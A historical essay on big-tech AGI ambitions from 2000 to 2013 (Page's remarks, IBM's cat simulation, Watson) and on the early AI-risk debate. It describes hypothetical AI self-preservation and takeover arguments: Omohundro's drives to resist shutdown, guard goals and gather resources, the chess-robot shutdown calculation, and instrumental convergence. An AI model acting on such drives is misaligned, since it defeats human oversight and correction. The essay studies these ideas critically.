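# How large technology companies pursued general machine intelligence in the early 2010s, and the public debate over its dangers

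## What general intelligence, machine learning and the risk argument meant around 2010

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. No such machine existed in 2010, and few computer scientists said they were trying to build one. Between 2010 and 2015, Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese search company Baidu built up machine learning laboratories, hired several of the field's leading researchers and bought start-ups, some of which named general intelligence as their goal. In the same years, the argument that such machines might endanger humanity spread from specialist workshops and internet forums to newspapers, especially after the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014.

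Machine learning and the risk argument had mostly separate origins. People who built speech recognisers in 2010 had little reason to read about the motives of hypothetical machines from philosophers, who wrote little about how to train neural networks.

### General and narrow systems

Nearly everything that AI researchers had built by 2010 was narrow AI, meaning systems built or trained for one kind of task, such as translation or chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could not have played draughts without a new program.

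Around 2010, the label "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) described a project's goal more than its performance, because nobody had finished a generally intelligent system. One project with that goal was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. His staff wrote down common-sense knowledge by hand in a formal language, on the theory that a program needs such knowledge for almost any task. According to Pei Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online overview that he has kept revising, the team expected to encode at least a million facts on subjects from weather to politics. Wang lists Cyc among the AGI projects but leaves out Watson, the IBM machine that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, because he does not see it as clearly aimed at general intelligence.

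The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) was still new around 2010. Goertzel wrote in an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 under the working title "Real AI", which he thought too provocative. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned afterwards that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. Some writers of the period used "strong AI" to mean much the same thing, although philosophers use that phrase for a claim about whether machines can have minds.

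Wang and Goertzel describe general intelligence as a general-purpose capability that extends to fundamentally new areas. They stress potential, meaning that the system could learn to handle a problem in any domain given the right experience, though it need not be able to solve everything from the start. Goertzel (2014) still called measures of partial progress controversial in *Artificial General Intelligence*, his survey of the field. A company could therefore describe a result as a step towards general intelligence, and there was no agreed test that could show otherwise.

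### Machine learning and neural networks

In machine learning, a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to data instead of following rules written by hand. A neural network is one kind of machine-learning program, made of many small units that very loosely resemble nerve cells. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products, and passes the total through a fixed function to get its output.

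Suppose a single unit identifies junk mail by counting how often the words "free" and "meeting" occur in a message. The weights start at 0.5 for "free" and −0.8 for "meeting". A message with "free" twice and "meeting" once gives 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. It turns 0.2 into about 0.55, which barely classifies the message as junk. If a person has labelled the message as junk, the correct output is 1, so the error is 0.45. The training procedure changes each weight by a small fraction of that error, multiplied by the weight's input. With a fraction of one tenth, the weights become about 0.59 and −0.755, and the same message scores about 0.60. The weight on "meeting" has risen too, probably wrongly, but training on other messages will lower it again. After many thousands of messages, the weights settle at values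 that also work tolerably well on mail that wasn't used in training.

One unit can only weigh evidence for and against. A network arranges units in layers, with each layer computing on the output of the one below, so higher units can respond to combinations, such as edges in a photograph that form shapes, and shapes that form a face. Researchers train the lower layers with backpropagation, a method they took up widely in the 1980s. It uses calculus to work out how the final error would change if each weight changed slightly. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers.

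The junk-mail example depends on labels. In unsupervised learning, the program looks for regularities in unlabelled data. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and learns which bring the most reward over time. Both attracted people who wanted to build general intelligence, because children learn without being given a million labelled pictures.

Most machine-learning researchers in 2010 preferred other methods to deep neural networks, partly because networks with many layers were hard to train. At each layer the logistic function passes back at most a quarter of the correction signal. Unless large weights make up for this, less than a millionth may remain after ten layers, and the layers nearest the input hardly learn. Training was also slow on the computers of the day, labelled data sets were small, and results depended on settings chosen by trial and error. A popular alternative, the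 support vector machine, looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes of example. Its training problem has a single best solution, which the algorithm can reliably find. With input features designed by experts, it often did as well as a neural network or better. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yann LeCun in New York and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal kept working on deep networks, and results in 2011 and 2012 won over much of the field.

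Philosophers had no better idea of what was coming. David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), then the fullest academic treatment of superhuman machines, lists machine learning as one possible route to human-level AI, alongside direct programming, artificial evolution and simulating a brain neuron by neuron. He thought the main obstacle was software, and that nobody had come close to the right algorithms.

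### The four premises of the risk argument

The case for danger came together from pieces that several authors wrote over half a century. It has four premises, and a reader can accept some and reject others:

1. Machines could reach human ability and pass it.
2. Improvement could feed on itself, because better machines would design better machines.
3. A capable machine may have almost any goal.
4. Most goals give a machine reasons to gain resources and to resist shutdown.

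If all of them are true, a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could do enormous damage. At worst, it could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, a danger called existential risk. The argument does not depend on the machine being conscious or hating anyone.

Chalmers gives two arguments that machines could reach human ability. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to emulate it, and if blind evolution produced human intelligence, deliberate engineering should be able to produce it faster. He then argues that whatever method produces a human-level machine can probably be improved, as almost every program can, which would lead to machines more intelligent than any human. He defines superintelligence as a machine far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is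 beyond a mouse. He says he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but puts the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, contributed the idea that improvement in machines could lead to further improvement. He reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every such activity will design better machines than people can, and those will design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The machine that started it would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) supported building such a machine early because he believed human survival depended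 on it, and he guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". The fear of losing control is older than his paper. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Turing in 1951 as expecting machines to overtake human powers quickly and at some stage to take control.

The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on an assumption that Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: each increase in intelligence must bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more capable than its maker, capability passes a hundred times the starting level after 49 generations. If the gains instead run 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, each machine still improves on its maker, but capability levels off about 21 per cent above the start and there is no explosion. Chalmers found the thesis plausible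 and supported it with comparisons between human designers, but in 2010 neither he nor anyone else had measurements of machines improving machines.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that intelligence and final goals are independent, so almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A highly intelligent system could use that skill to count the grains of sand on an island, calculate the digits of pi or make paperclips. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which machines are possible and leaves open which ones engineers would build, although Bostrom also thinks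 a simple goal would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values.

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, had already argued that systems with very different goals would behave in some of the same ways. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), published in conference proceedings in early 2008, lists tendencies he expected in any sufficiently advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted", including improving itself, protecting its goals from alteration, protecting itself from harm and acquiring resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a short talk from March 2008, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. The robot can't play while it is switched off, so by its own measure almost any other outcome is better, and a sufficiently capable robot would act to prevent the switch-off. To illustrate with invented numbers,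 if the robot's planning forecasts 1,000 more wins, a step that cuts the risk of shutdown by one percentage point is worth ten games. Space, matter and energy are useful for similar reasons, whatever the system's goal.

Bostrom's version of this idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, is more guarded. Omohundro made his claim about almost every sufficiently powerful system, while Bostrom wrote of a wide range of goals and situations. Bostrom also noted that the presence of rival machines, or the lack of technology for gathering resources easily, could change what it made sense for a system to do. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can do things for instrumental reasons, such as filing tax returns, without having an urge to do them.

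Critics attacked the argument at different points, and the quarrels of the following years are easier to follow with the targets side by side.

| Objection | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| Human thought involves something that no computer can reproduce (the philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus, the physicist Roger Penrose) | Machines could reach human ability |
| A machine might behave intelligently and understand nothing (the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block) | Machines could reach human ability, but only if "ability" includes inner understanding; Chalmers defines it by behaviour |
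| Human-level machines are too far off to think about now | Machines could reach human ability, at least on a timescale that matters |
| There is no single thing called general intelligence | Machines could reach human ability, and improvement could feed on itself |
| Each gain would make the next one smaller, or energy and materials would run short | Improvement could feed on itself |
| A sufficiently intelligent mind would see what is right and act on it | A capable machine may have almost any goal |
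| Somebody could pull the plug | Most goals give reasons to resist shutdown, and a capable machine could act on them |
| A machine that only answers questions has no goals of its own | Most goals give reasons to gain resources and resist shutdown: here there is no goal to start from |

As Chalmers reads him, Dreyfus denied only that the brain follows symbolic rules, and allowed that it might be another kind of mechanical system, perhaps like a neural network. Other replies dispute none of the argument's premises. Designers might manage to choose good goals for the machine, or people might decide not to build it. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was a lack of will, in either humans or machines.

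### Who took part

Researchers at the large companies had the most computers and data. In 2010 most of them worked on products such as search, advertising, translation and speech recognition, and their papers seldom mentioned AGI. They collaborated freely with university researchers. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, wrote the standard AI textbook with Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Its 2010 edition includes AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's conjecture that a machine set to prove a hard mathematical theorem might use all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers.

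Wang recounts that academic AI researchers had largely turned from general-purpose systems to particular problems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the general problem had proved so hard. People discussed superhuman machines mainly in internet forums, popular books and private workshops, and Chalmers suspected that the subject's speculative flavour kept academics away. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was among the exceptions. Chalmers's own article drew 26 contributions to a journal symposium, and he responded to them in *The Singularity: A Reply*.

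Few people used the name AGI for their own work. About 40 researchers attended their first workshop in 2006. They held regular conferences from 2008 and started a journal in 2009, without agreeing on a definition or a method. Omohundro gave his chess-robot talk at their 2008 conference in Memphis. Danger was a familiar topic there, but according to Wang, most AGI researchers expect their work to benefit humanity and would rather speed it up.

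The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American non-profit funded by donations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and in 2013 it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Singularity" was a popular word for the intelligence explosion, and for several looser ideas about accelerating technology. The Institute took the danger more seriously than almost anyone else, but in 2011 Yudkowsky still hoped to build a self-improving machine himself, once he knew how to guarantee that it would keep its original goals. He called such a machine "friendly AI".

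The Institute influenced the written argument more than its size would suggest. An invitation to its 2009 Singularity Summit in New York spurred Chalmers to work on the subject. Omohundro credited Carl Shulman with additions to his paper, Chalmers thanked Shulman and Michael Vassar, and Bostrom thanked Luke Muehlhauser; all three men held posts at the Institute in these years. To a fair degree, the writers whom later critics cited as separate authorities were reading one another's drafts.

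## What Google and IBM said and showed before the deep learning results, 2000 to 2011

By early 2011, some people around the Singularity Institute believed that Google had a team working on AGI. Outsiders had suspected this for years, mostly because of what Google's co-founder Larry Page said in public. Talk of a secret project came almost entirely from people outside the company. Page's speeches are good evidence of what he wanted, but the papers Google's researchers published are better evidence of what they were building.

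### Page on search as artificial intelligence

Page's father was a professor of computer science and artificial intelligence at Michigan State University. In 2000, when Google was two years old, an interviewer asked Page what he expected to be doing in ten or 20 years. He replied that artificial intelligence "would be the ultimate version of Google", according to the transcript in the Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*. Fortune (2025) dates the interview to October of that year. Page reasoned that a perfect search engine would understand everything on the web and exactly what the user wanted, and that it could answer almost any question because almost everything is on the web. He called that "obviously artificial intelligence". He added that Google was "nowhere near doing that now" and could only get closer in small steps.

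In May 2002 he told a Stanford audience that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete", computer scientists' slang for a problem as hard as building human-level intelligence. At Google's European Zeitgeist conference in May 2006, he said the ultimate search engine would understand everything in the world, according to British television coverage cited in Battelle's *When You're Worth More Than Ten Billion…* (2006). He estimated that search was about 5 per cent of the way there, and said many of Google's systems already used learning techniques. The Rough Type blog post *Inside the Google mind* reports that he refused to predict a date, but Goertzel, who relied on the same blogger's report of the talk, understood him to mean that AI could arrive in just a few years.

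The most quoted remark came in February 2007, when Larry Page gave a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in San Francisco. "We have some people at Google (who) are really trying to build artificial intelligence", he said, and to do it on a large scale, according to the news item *Google Founder Tells AAAS Scientists They Need to Market Better* (2007). He also said that very few people were working on the problem, and that he didn't think it was as far off as people believed.

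*Google and AI*, a 2007 blog post by the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha, records Page's argument for his optimism. Human DNA comes to about 600 megabytes when compressed, less than a modern operating system, and it includes the instructions for building a brain. Page concluded that the brain's algorithms are "probably not that complicated", and that AI would need a lot of computation more than clever algorithms. If he was right, and Chalmers was wrong to see software as the main obstacle, the scarce resource was computers, and Google had more of them than almost anyone.

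The figure is reasonable. The genome has about three billion base pairs, and each takes two bits to record, which makes 750 megabytes before compression. That limits how much design a brain can inherit, but not what it learns after birth. A short program can also be very hard to find. A file of 600 megabytes has 4.8 billion bits, so there are 2 to the power of 4.8 billion such files, and knowing that one of them would work is little help in finding it.

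Readers of *Larry Page on AI* (Battelle, 2007) raised related objections within days. One pointed out that DNA needs many developmental cues from outside it to produce a human, and that it certainly isn't the program that runs a mind. Another noticed that Page had never said which kind of AI he meant. A company that leaves the term undefined can claim success at any time, and can truthfully describe people who work on translation as trying to build artificial intelligence.

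An essay by George Dyson, a historian of technology, about his visit to Google also raised suspicion that the company was building an AI. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Building Out Artificial Intelligence?* (2006) repeated its best-known line, in which an unnamed employee told Dyson that Google was scanning books "to be read by an AI" and not by people. That could mean a thinking machine, but it could also describe any program that indexes books or learns word statistics from them. Dyson also speculated that a true AI would avoid revealing itself in case people tried to shut it down. In a passage that Rough Type quotes, he wrote that the real sign of one would be a circle of cheerful, well-nourished people around it, a description that suited Google, which was famous for its free food. If both silence and contented staff count as evidence of an AI, it is hard to see how Google could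 have shown that it didn't have one.

### What Google published

Google's research papers from these years describe narrow AI on a very large scale. One example is *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), by Thorsten Brants and four Google colleagues. Its language model counts phrases and has little to do with the chatbots of the 2020s. To judge how well "Friday" follows the words "flew to Paris on", the program divides the number of times the whole five-word phrase occurs in its training text by the number of times the first four words occur together. If the full phrase never occurs, the program drops the first word, tries the shorter phrase and multiplies the result by 0.4 as a penalty. The translation system combines these scores with others that measure faithfulness to the original, and picks the sentence with the best combined score.

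Brants and his colleagues trained the largest version on about two trillion words, and translations kept improving as they added text. Two years later, Norvig and two other Google researchers, Alon Halevy and Fernando Pereira, argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that for language problems, simple methods with a lot of data tend to beat elaborate methods with less data.

Neither paper describes a system that makes plans or applies what it has learned about translation to other kinds of tasks. Both are consistent with Page's guess that computation would matter more than cleverness, but a company could accept that guess and still only want better translation. Published papers can't rule out unpublished work, and outsiders had to rely on insiders to learn about it.

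### Goertzel's visit in 2007

One of them was Goertzel, who gave a talk on AGI to Google researchers in May 2007 and spoke to some of them afterwards. In a blog post about the visit, *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, he concluded that Google probably wasn't. Before the talk he had told Norvig that some AGI researchers suspected Google of running a top-secret project, and Norvig used this in his introduction to the talk.

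As Goertzel recalled it, Norvig told the audience that Page had asked him whether Google shouldn't be doing something about "this Strong AI stuff." Norvig said he agreed and went back to his desk to add "Human-level intelligence" to the project management software for the year 2030. The software's dates didn't go that far, so he first had to write some scripts to extend them. Within an hour, somebody had added the Macintosh port, dated 90 days later.

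Goertzel warned that he was paraphrasing from memory and took the story as at most half serious, so it is weak evidence that Google forecast AGI in 2030. It does suggest that Norvig, Google's director of research, felt comfortable making fun of the idea in front of his staff, which would have been odd if some of them were working on AGI. Goertzel suggested, less charitably, that setting the goal 23 years away might be a way of calling it somebody else's problem. Norvig told him that he saw himself as building useful tools that would speed up everyone's work, including that of future AGI researchers.

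Goertzel's other reasons for doubt concerned Google's culture. He thought the company hired great programmers and would have turned away a gifted AGI theorist who was only an ordinary programmer. An unnamed friend who researched AGI had interviewed at a Google office and found the staff much more interested in his programming than in his research. Google's approach to AI relied on data such as text, maps and clicks on advertisements, but Goertzel thought AGI was "a deep conceptual problem" about understanding cognition, which good code and masses of data would not solve. When a reader pointed out that internal Google papers listed having the world's top AI laboratory as a company goal, Goertzel replied that in practice this meant narrow AI.

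Even if he was right that Google had no AGI project, he could have been wrong about why that mattered. He assumed that building general intelligence first requires a theory of the mind. Page was betting that it requires mostly computation, and if so, the engineers building Google's data centres and learning systems were already doing the relevant work. The visit couldn't settle this disagreement because it could only show what Google was doing in 2007, not how AGI would eventually be built.

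Goertzel was also a competitor who ran Novamente, a small company trying to build AGI, and he admitted that Google's lack of interest suited his business. He had a reason to believe that insight would matter more than money and computers, because insight was what Novamente could claim to have. However, he said he had looked for evidence against his view during the visit and found none. He predicted that if Google ever got an AGI, "they will buy it rather than build it". Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 partly fits that forecast, although DeepMind had not built an AGI.

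### The "AGI team"

The phrase "Google's AGI team" comes from notes by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell (Karnofsky, 2011). He had interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the Singularity Institute to decide what to tell donors. He told them that few impressive people endorsed the Institute's mission and its ability to carry it out. They named two wealthy backers, the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, then offered "smaller signs of external validation". One was that "A friend of the community was hired for Google's AGI team", and that another friend might be hired soon.

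The notes don't name the friend or describe the team. They are also imprecise about Google elsewhere, referring to "Google's AGI 2011 Conference" when this was the AGI researchers' own annual conference, which Google hosted that year at its headquarters. A supporter of the Institute later complained online that Murray had been the wrong person to interview. Karnofsky replied that Michael Vassar of the Institute had arranged the meeting, and that Vassar and another colleague, Amy Willey, had sent corrections to the notes. At least three people from the Institute had a chance to correct the phrase but left it in, which indicates that they found it believable, though none of them worked at Google.

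Tallinn went further in a phone call on 10 May 2011, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited into a transcript. He named a Google employee, Moshe Looks, as "the lead AGI developer at Google". The third person on the call was Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic a decade later. Amodei suggested that over the next few years Google or Facebook might produce insights that changed people's view of intelligent systems and made the Institute's work irrelevant. Tallinn thought this unlikely, except possibly from Google, "which actually is working on AGI". He expected more from neuroscientists and AGI start-ups.

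Looks had worked at Google since 2007, attended the AGI conferences, and had written a paper with Goertzel on how to represent programs for general intelligence. According to Tallinn, he told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". The Institute's blog had described him as a scientific adviser. When readers discussed Karnofsky's notes online, one of them guessed that Looks was the source of the story, and that "AGI team" probably just meant Google's ordinary research division.

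The simplest guess is that Google employed at least one researcher who cared about AGI, and a small circle of his acquaintances spoke of his interest as if it were a team. Murray and Tallinn belonged to that circle, so their statements hardly count as independent reports.

By October 2012 Muehlhauser, who then ran the Institute, had suggested that Google might have no AGI team. Google began a large neural-network project in 2011, but nothing connects it with Looks or with the phrase in Karnofsky's notes.

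### IBM's cat-scale simulation

IBM made its claims in press releases and on television, so outsiders had much more to examine. In November 2009 the company announced a simulation larger in scale than a cat's cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Modha led the project. He had noted Page's remarks about computation and the brain two years earlier.

*The Cat Is Out of the Bag*, a conference paper by Modha and his colleagues, described a simulation of 1.6 billion neurons, roughly twice as many as in a cat's cortex, with 8.87 trillion connections, or synapses. The team used a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. Each simulated neuron added up the signals it received and fired a pulse when the total passed a threshold, and the synapses changed strength depending on the timing of the pulses. The simulation ran hundreds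 of times slower than a living brain.

Within days, the neuroscientist Henry Markram sent an angry letter to a senior IBM executive and copied in journalists. He called the claim a "hoax" and a public relations stunt, and wrote that the simulation was less complex than even an ant's brain. He objected mainly that Modha's team had treated each neuron as a single point, while a real neuron has long branches whose many ion channels affect how signals combine. Markram said that researchers had run networks of such points for decades, and that anybody with a large enough computer could simulate a billion of them. IBM stood by its announcement.

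Markram also had a stake. He directed the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which used an IBM supercomputer to simulate about 10,000 neurons of a rat's cortex in far greater detail, and in July 2009 he had told a TED audience that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. But he was right on the narrow point. "Cat-scale" referred to the number of parts. The paper reported processing speed, memory use and patterns of activity, and the system could do nothing that a cat does. His own approach didn't solve that problem either, because more realistic neurons still need the right connections, and nobody had a wiring diagram of a cat's brain.

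The result helps test Page's argument. By 2009 a laboratory could buy enough computing power to simulate as many neurons and synapses as an animal's cortex contains, though slower than real time. But without the right wiring or learning rule, the simulation did not behave like a cat.

### Watson and the quiz show

IBM's other demonstration, Watson, played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, something that people recognised as intelligent. On the show, the host reads out clues and contestants race to press a buzzer. The first to buzz must respond in the form of a question, and loses the value of the clue if the response is wrong. The clues cover almost any subject and often contain puns or hints, so contestants need broad knowledge. They also need to judge when they are too unsure to buzz. David Ferrucci's team at IBM spent about four years on Watson. *Building Watson* (2010) describes its software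 design, DeepQA, whose name does not refer to deep learning.

One of the team's examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". DeepQA first parses the clue to work out its grammar and what sort of thing it asks for. Here the answer is a "he", the person who was pardoned. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team found about 2,500 types of answer, too many to write a separate method for each.

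Next, the software runs many searches through its stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports and other texts for possible answers. It is designed to collect a few hundred, because it can't recover a correct answer missed at this stage. Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford would both turn up. A quick filter removes the weakest answers, and the software searches again for evidence about the rest.

Dozens of separate programs then score the evidence. Suppose a search finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A program that counts matching words rates Ford and Nixon about equally, because both names occur in the same sentence. Another program compares the grammar, finds that Nixon received the pardon, and scores him much higher. Others check dates, places, or whether the candidate answer is the right type of thing.

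Ferrucci's team used machine learning on old clues with known answers to decide how much weight to give each score. The method works like the junk-mail filter, with scores in place of word counts. In an example with invented figures, the weights are 1 for matching words, 3 for grammar and 2 for type, and 4 is subtracted from the weighted total. Nixon scores 0.9, 0.9 and 1, which gives 1.6 and a confidence of about 83 per cent. Ford scores 0.9, 0.1 and 1, which gives −0.8 and about 31 per cent. The real system used hundreds of scores and several stages of ranking.

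Finally, Watson had to decide whether to buzz. A right answer gained the value of the clue and a wrong one lost it, so an attempt gained money on average only if the confidence was above 50 per cent. Watson adjusted its threshold to the state of the game, taking more risks when it was behind.

On a single processor, all this took about two hours per clue. IBM spread the work over 90 servers with 2,880 processor cores and 16 terabytes of memory, which cut the time to about three seconds. Watson had no internet connection during play. It couldn't see or hear, so it received each clue as text when the human contestants could read it. In the first game it repeated a wrong answer that Ken Jennings had just given, because it couldn't hear him.

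The match against Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's two most successful players, aired from 14 to 16 February 2011. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. Some of the margin came from Watson's speed on the buzzer. Strong players know the answers to most clues, and Watson could consistently press its button almost as soon as the signal allowed.

Watson's most famous mistake came in the last round of the first game, where contestants bet before they see the clue and everyone has to answer. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city whose largest airport is named for a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named for a Second World War battle. The answer was Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway. Watson answered "Toronto", followed by a row of question marks.

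Watson's confidence was about 14 per cent for Toronto and 11 per cent for Chicago, so in an ordinary round it would not have answered. It had bet only $947. Ferrucci explained that Watson had learned to treat category titles as weak hints, because on *Jeopardy!* they often don't say what type of answer the clue wants, and the clue itself didn't include the words "U.S. city". There are American towns called Toronto, and the Canadian city has a baseball team in the American League, which made the evidence less clear. The second half of the clue was also hard to parse because it leaves out the word "airport" and the verb.

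Most people who have never heard of Midway would still rule out Toronto straight away, because they treat the country given by the category as a requirement. In DeepQA the country was one score among hundreds, weighted by how useful such hints had been in past games. The confidence estimate correctly showed that the answer was probably wrong, but the software had no further step for working out why and reconsidering. To use Watson for another subject, its builders also needed new documents, new questions with known answers for training, and often new scoring programs.

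## The dispute over danger while it was still a specialist subject, 2009 to 2013

In 2008, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI research, set up a panel on the long-term effects of the field. The society's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, led the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The dangers of superhuman machines remained a minority interest for another five years, and people argued about them largely in blog posts, emailed interviews and small conferences.

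### The AAAI panel

AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, Stanford researchers who both led projects at Google within a few years. After months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genetic material. Horvitz and Selman (2009) explain in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that they liked the symbolism but thought the two situations very different. The biologists had urgently needed to deal with a new technique, while AI researchers openly called their own field's pace disappointing.

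One group of members reviewed the literature on the intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about such an explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling the public that these outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

The interim report gives no probabilities, no count of dissenters, and no indication of which premise of the risk argument the members rejected. Someone who thinks human-level machines are centuries away and someone who thinks machines would soon reach a limit in improving themselves would both count as sceptics, but evidence of fast progress should worry only the first. Some panellists also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to work out how likely the different versions were, so it is hard to see how the panel could confidently call one unlikely.

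The panel was more willing to plan ahead for human attackers. Its members imagined malicious software that learns about its victims over a long period and then acts against them. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case but recommended doing defensive research before one occurred.

About five years later, in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. Members found the warnings, which came from outside AI, alarmist. He added that a good fraction of researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work. This suggests that the scepticism of 2009 rested partly on slow progress. But John Markoff (2016) of the New York Times reported that most AI researchers still discounted an intelligence explosion.

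### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel was closer to the Singularity Institute than most of its critics were. The Institute helped fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, in 2008, and for a while he held the title of Director of Research there. When he described OpenCog on his blog in 2010, commenters influenced by the Institute told him they hoped he would fail, because they believed an AGI without a proof of safety would kill everyone.

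Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. He objected to the claim that it was highly likely to do so unless its designers could prove it safe. He couldn't find a clear written argument for this, so he put one together from conversations and online posts:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
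- Human values are fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon drift into disregarding people.
- An AGI above a certain level would be fairly likely to improve itself very fast, in what the Institute's circle called a "hard takeoff".
- Unless the machine started with a provably safe design, the takeoff would probably end in disaster.

He found the claim about random minds plausible but not convincing, and he doubted the rest. Human values seemed robust to him because they have changed throughout history and come in many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a machine had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected the path to that point to be fairly gradual.

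The claim about random minds is weaker than Goertzel allowed, because nobody builds a mind by picking one at random, a point he himself made to Anna Salamon of the Institute. *[draft] Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, a supporter's attempt to write up the missing argument, starts from that exchange and argues that human concepts are difficult, so a machine would be unfriendly by default. This version is stronger because it concerns the machines engineers would actually build.

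Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a physical machine depends on assumptions about physics, and nobody knows how to write "friendly to humans" as a precise mathematical goal. He suspected that any general intelligence running on a realistic amount of computing power would be partly unpredictable.

The Institute had no proof to offer either. Yudkowsky told an interviewer in 2011 that a self-modifying machine should want to keep its goals, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. He admitted he couldn't formalize this argument. One obstacle was Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a sufficiently powerful proof system could establish that everything it proves is true, it could prove any statement, including false ones. A machine that requires proof before it changes itself therefore has trouble verifying a successor that reasons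 exactly as it does.

Goertzel proposed instead to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot servants, and study their ethics by experiment. People could then decide whether to continue, pause or build a machine to guard against other machines. He worried more about "nasty humans" misusing early systems, and he thought delaying AGI would lead to deaths it could prevent. His plan works if dangerous tendencies appear while the machines are still weak. But years of experiments could give false reassurance if a machine behaves well only because it lacks the ability or opportunity to behave badly.

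Goertzel had listed the economist Robin Hanson among the futurists who rejected the Scary Idea. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, Hanson rejected the story of an unnoticed machine in a basement that takes over the world within a month. But he expected growth to speed up suddenly, most future intelligence to run on machines, and competition to produce creatures whose values differ from ours. In that sense, he considered a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI likely. He saw little point in trying to prevent it soon, and thought that trying to form a world government to do so would be riskier.

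In *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, one reader asked the Institute for the probabilities and the chain of reasoning that had made friendly AI its top priority. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's director, said he shared Goertzel's complaint about the lack of a clear, formal argument. He wished Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written something like Chalmers's article ten years earlier.

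Muehlhauser offered a new paper, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), as the Institute's latest statement. Goertzel mostly agreed with it because its main claims were milder: human-level AI had a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, an intelligence explosion might well follow, and an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value. These claims don't imply that an AGI without a safety proof would almost certainly kill everyone. Goertzel was right that the Institute hadn't published an argument for that stronger claim, though the claim could still be true.

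Goertzel and Muehlhauser also disagreed about whether a superintelligence could keep a ridiculous goal, such as turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel thought real systems lack the resources to run everything through explicit goals, so a highly intelligent one would drift away from such a goal as it interacted with the world. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this. Muehlhauser relied on Omohundro's argument that a machine judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has. That argument is strong for a program with a separate, fixed goal, but weaker for one whose goals are mixed up with everything else it has learned.

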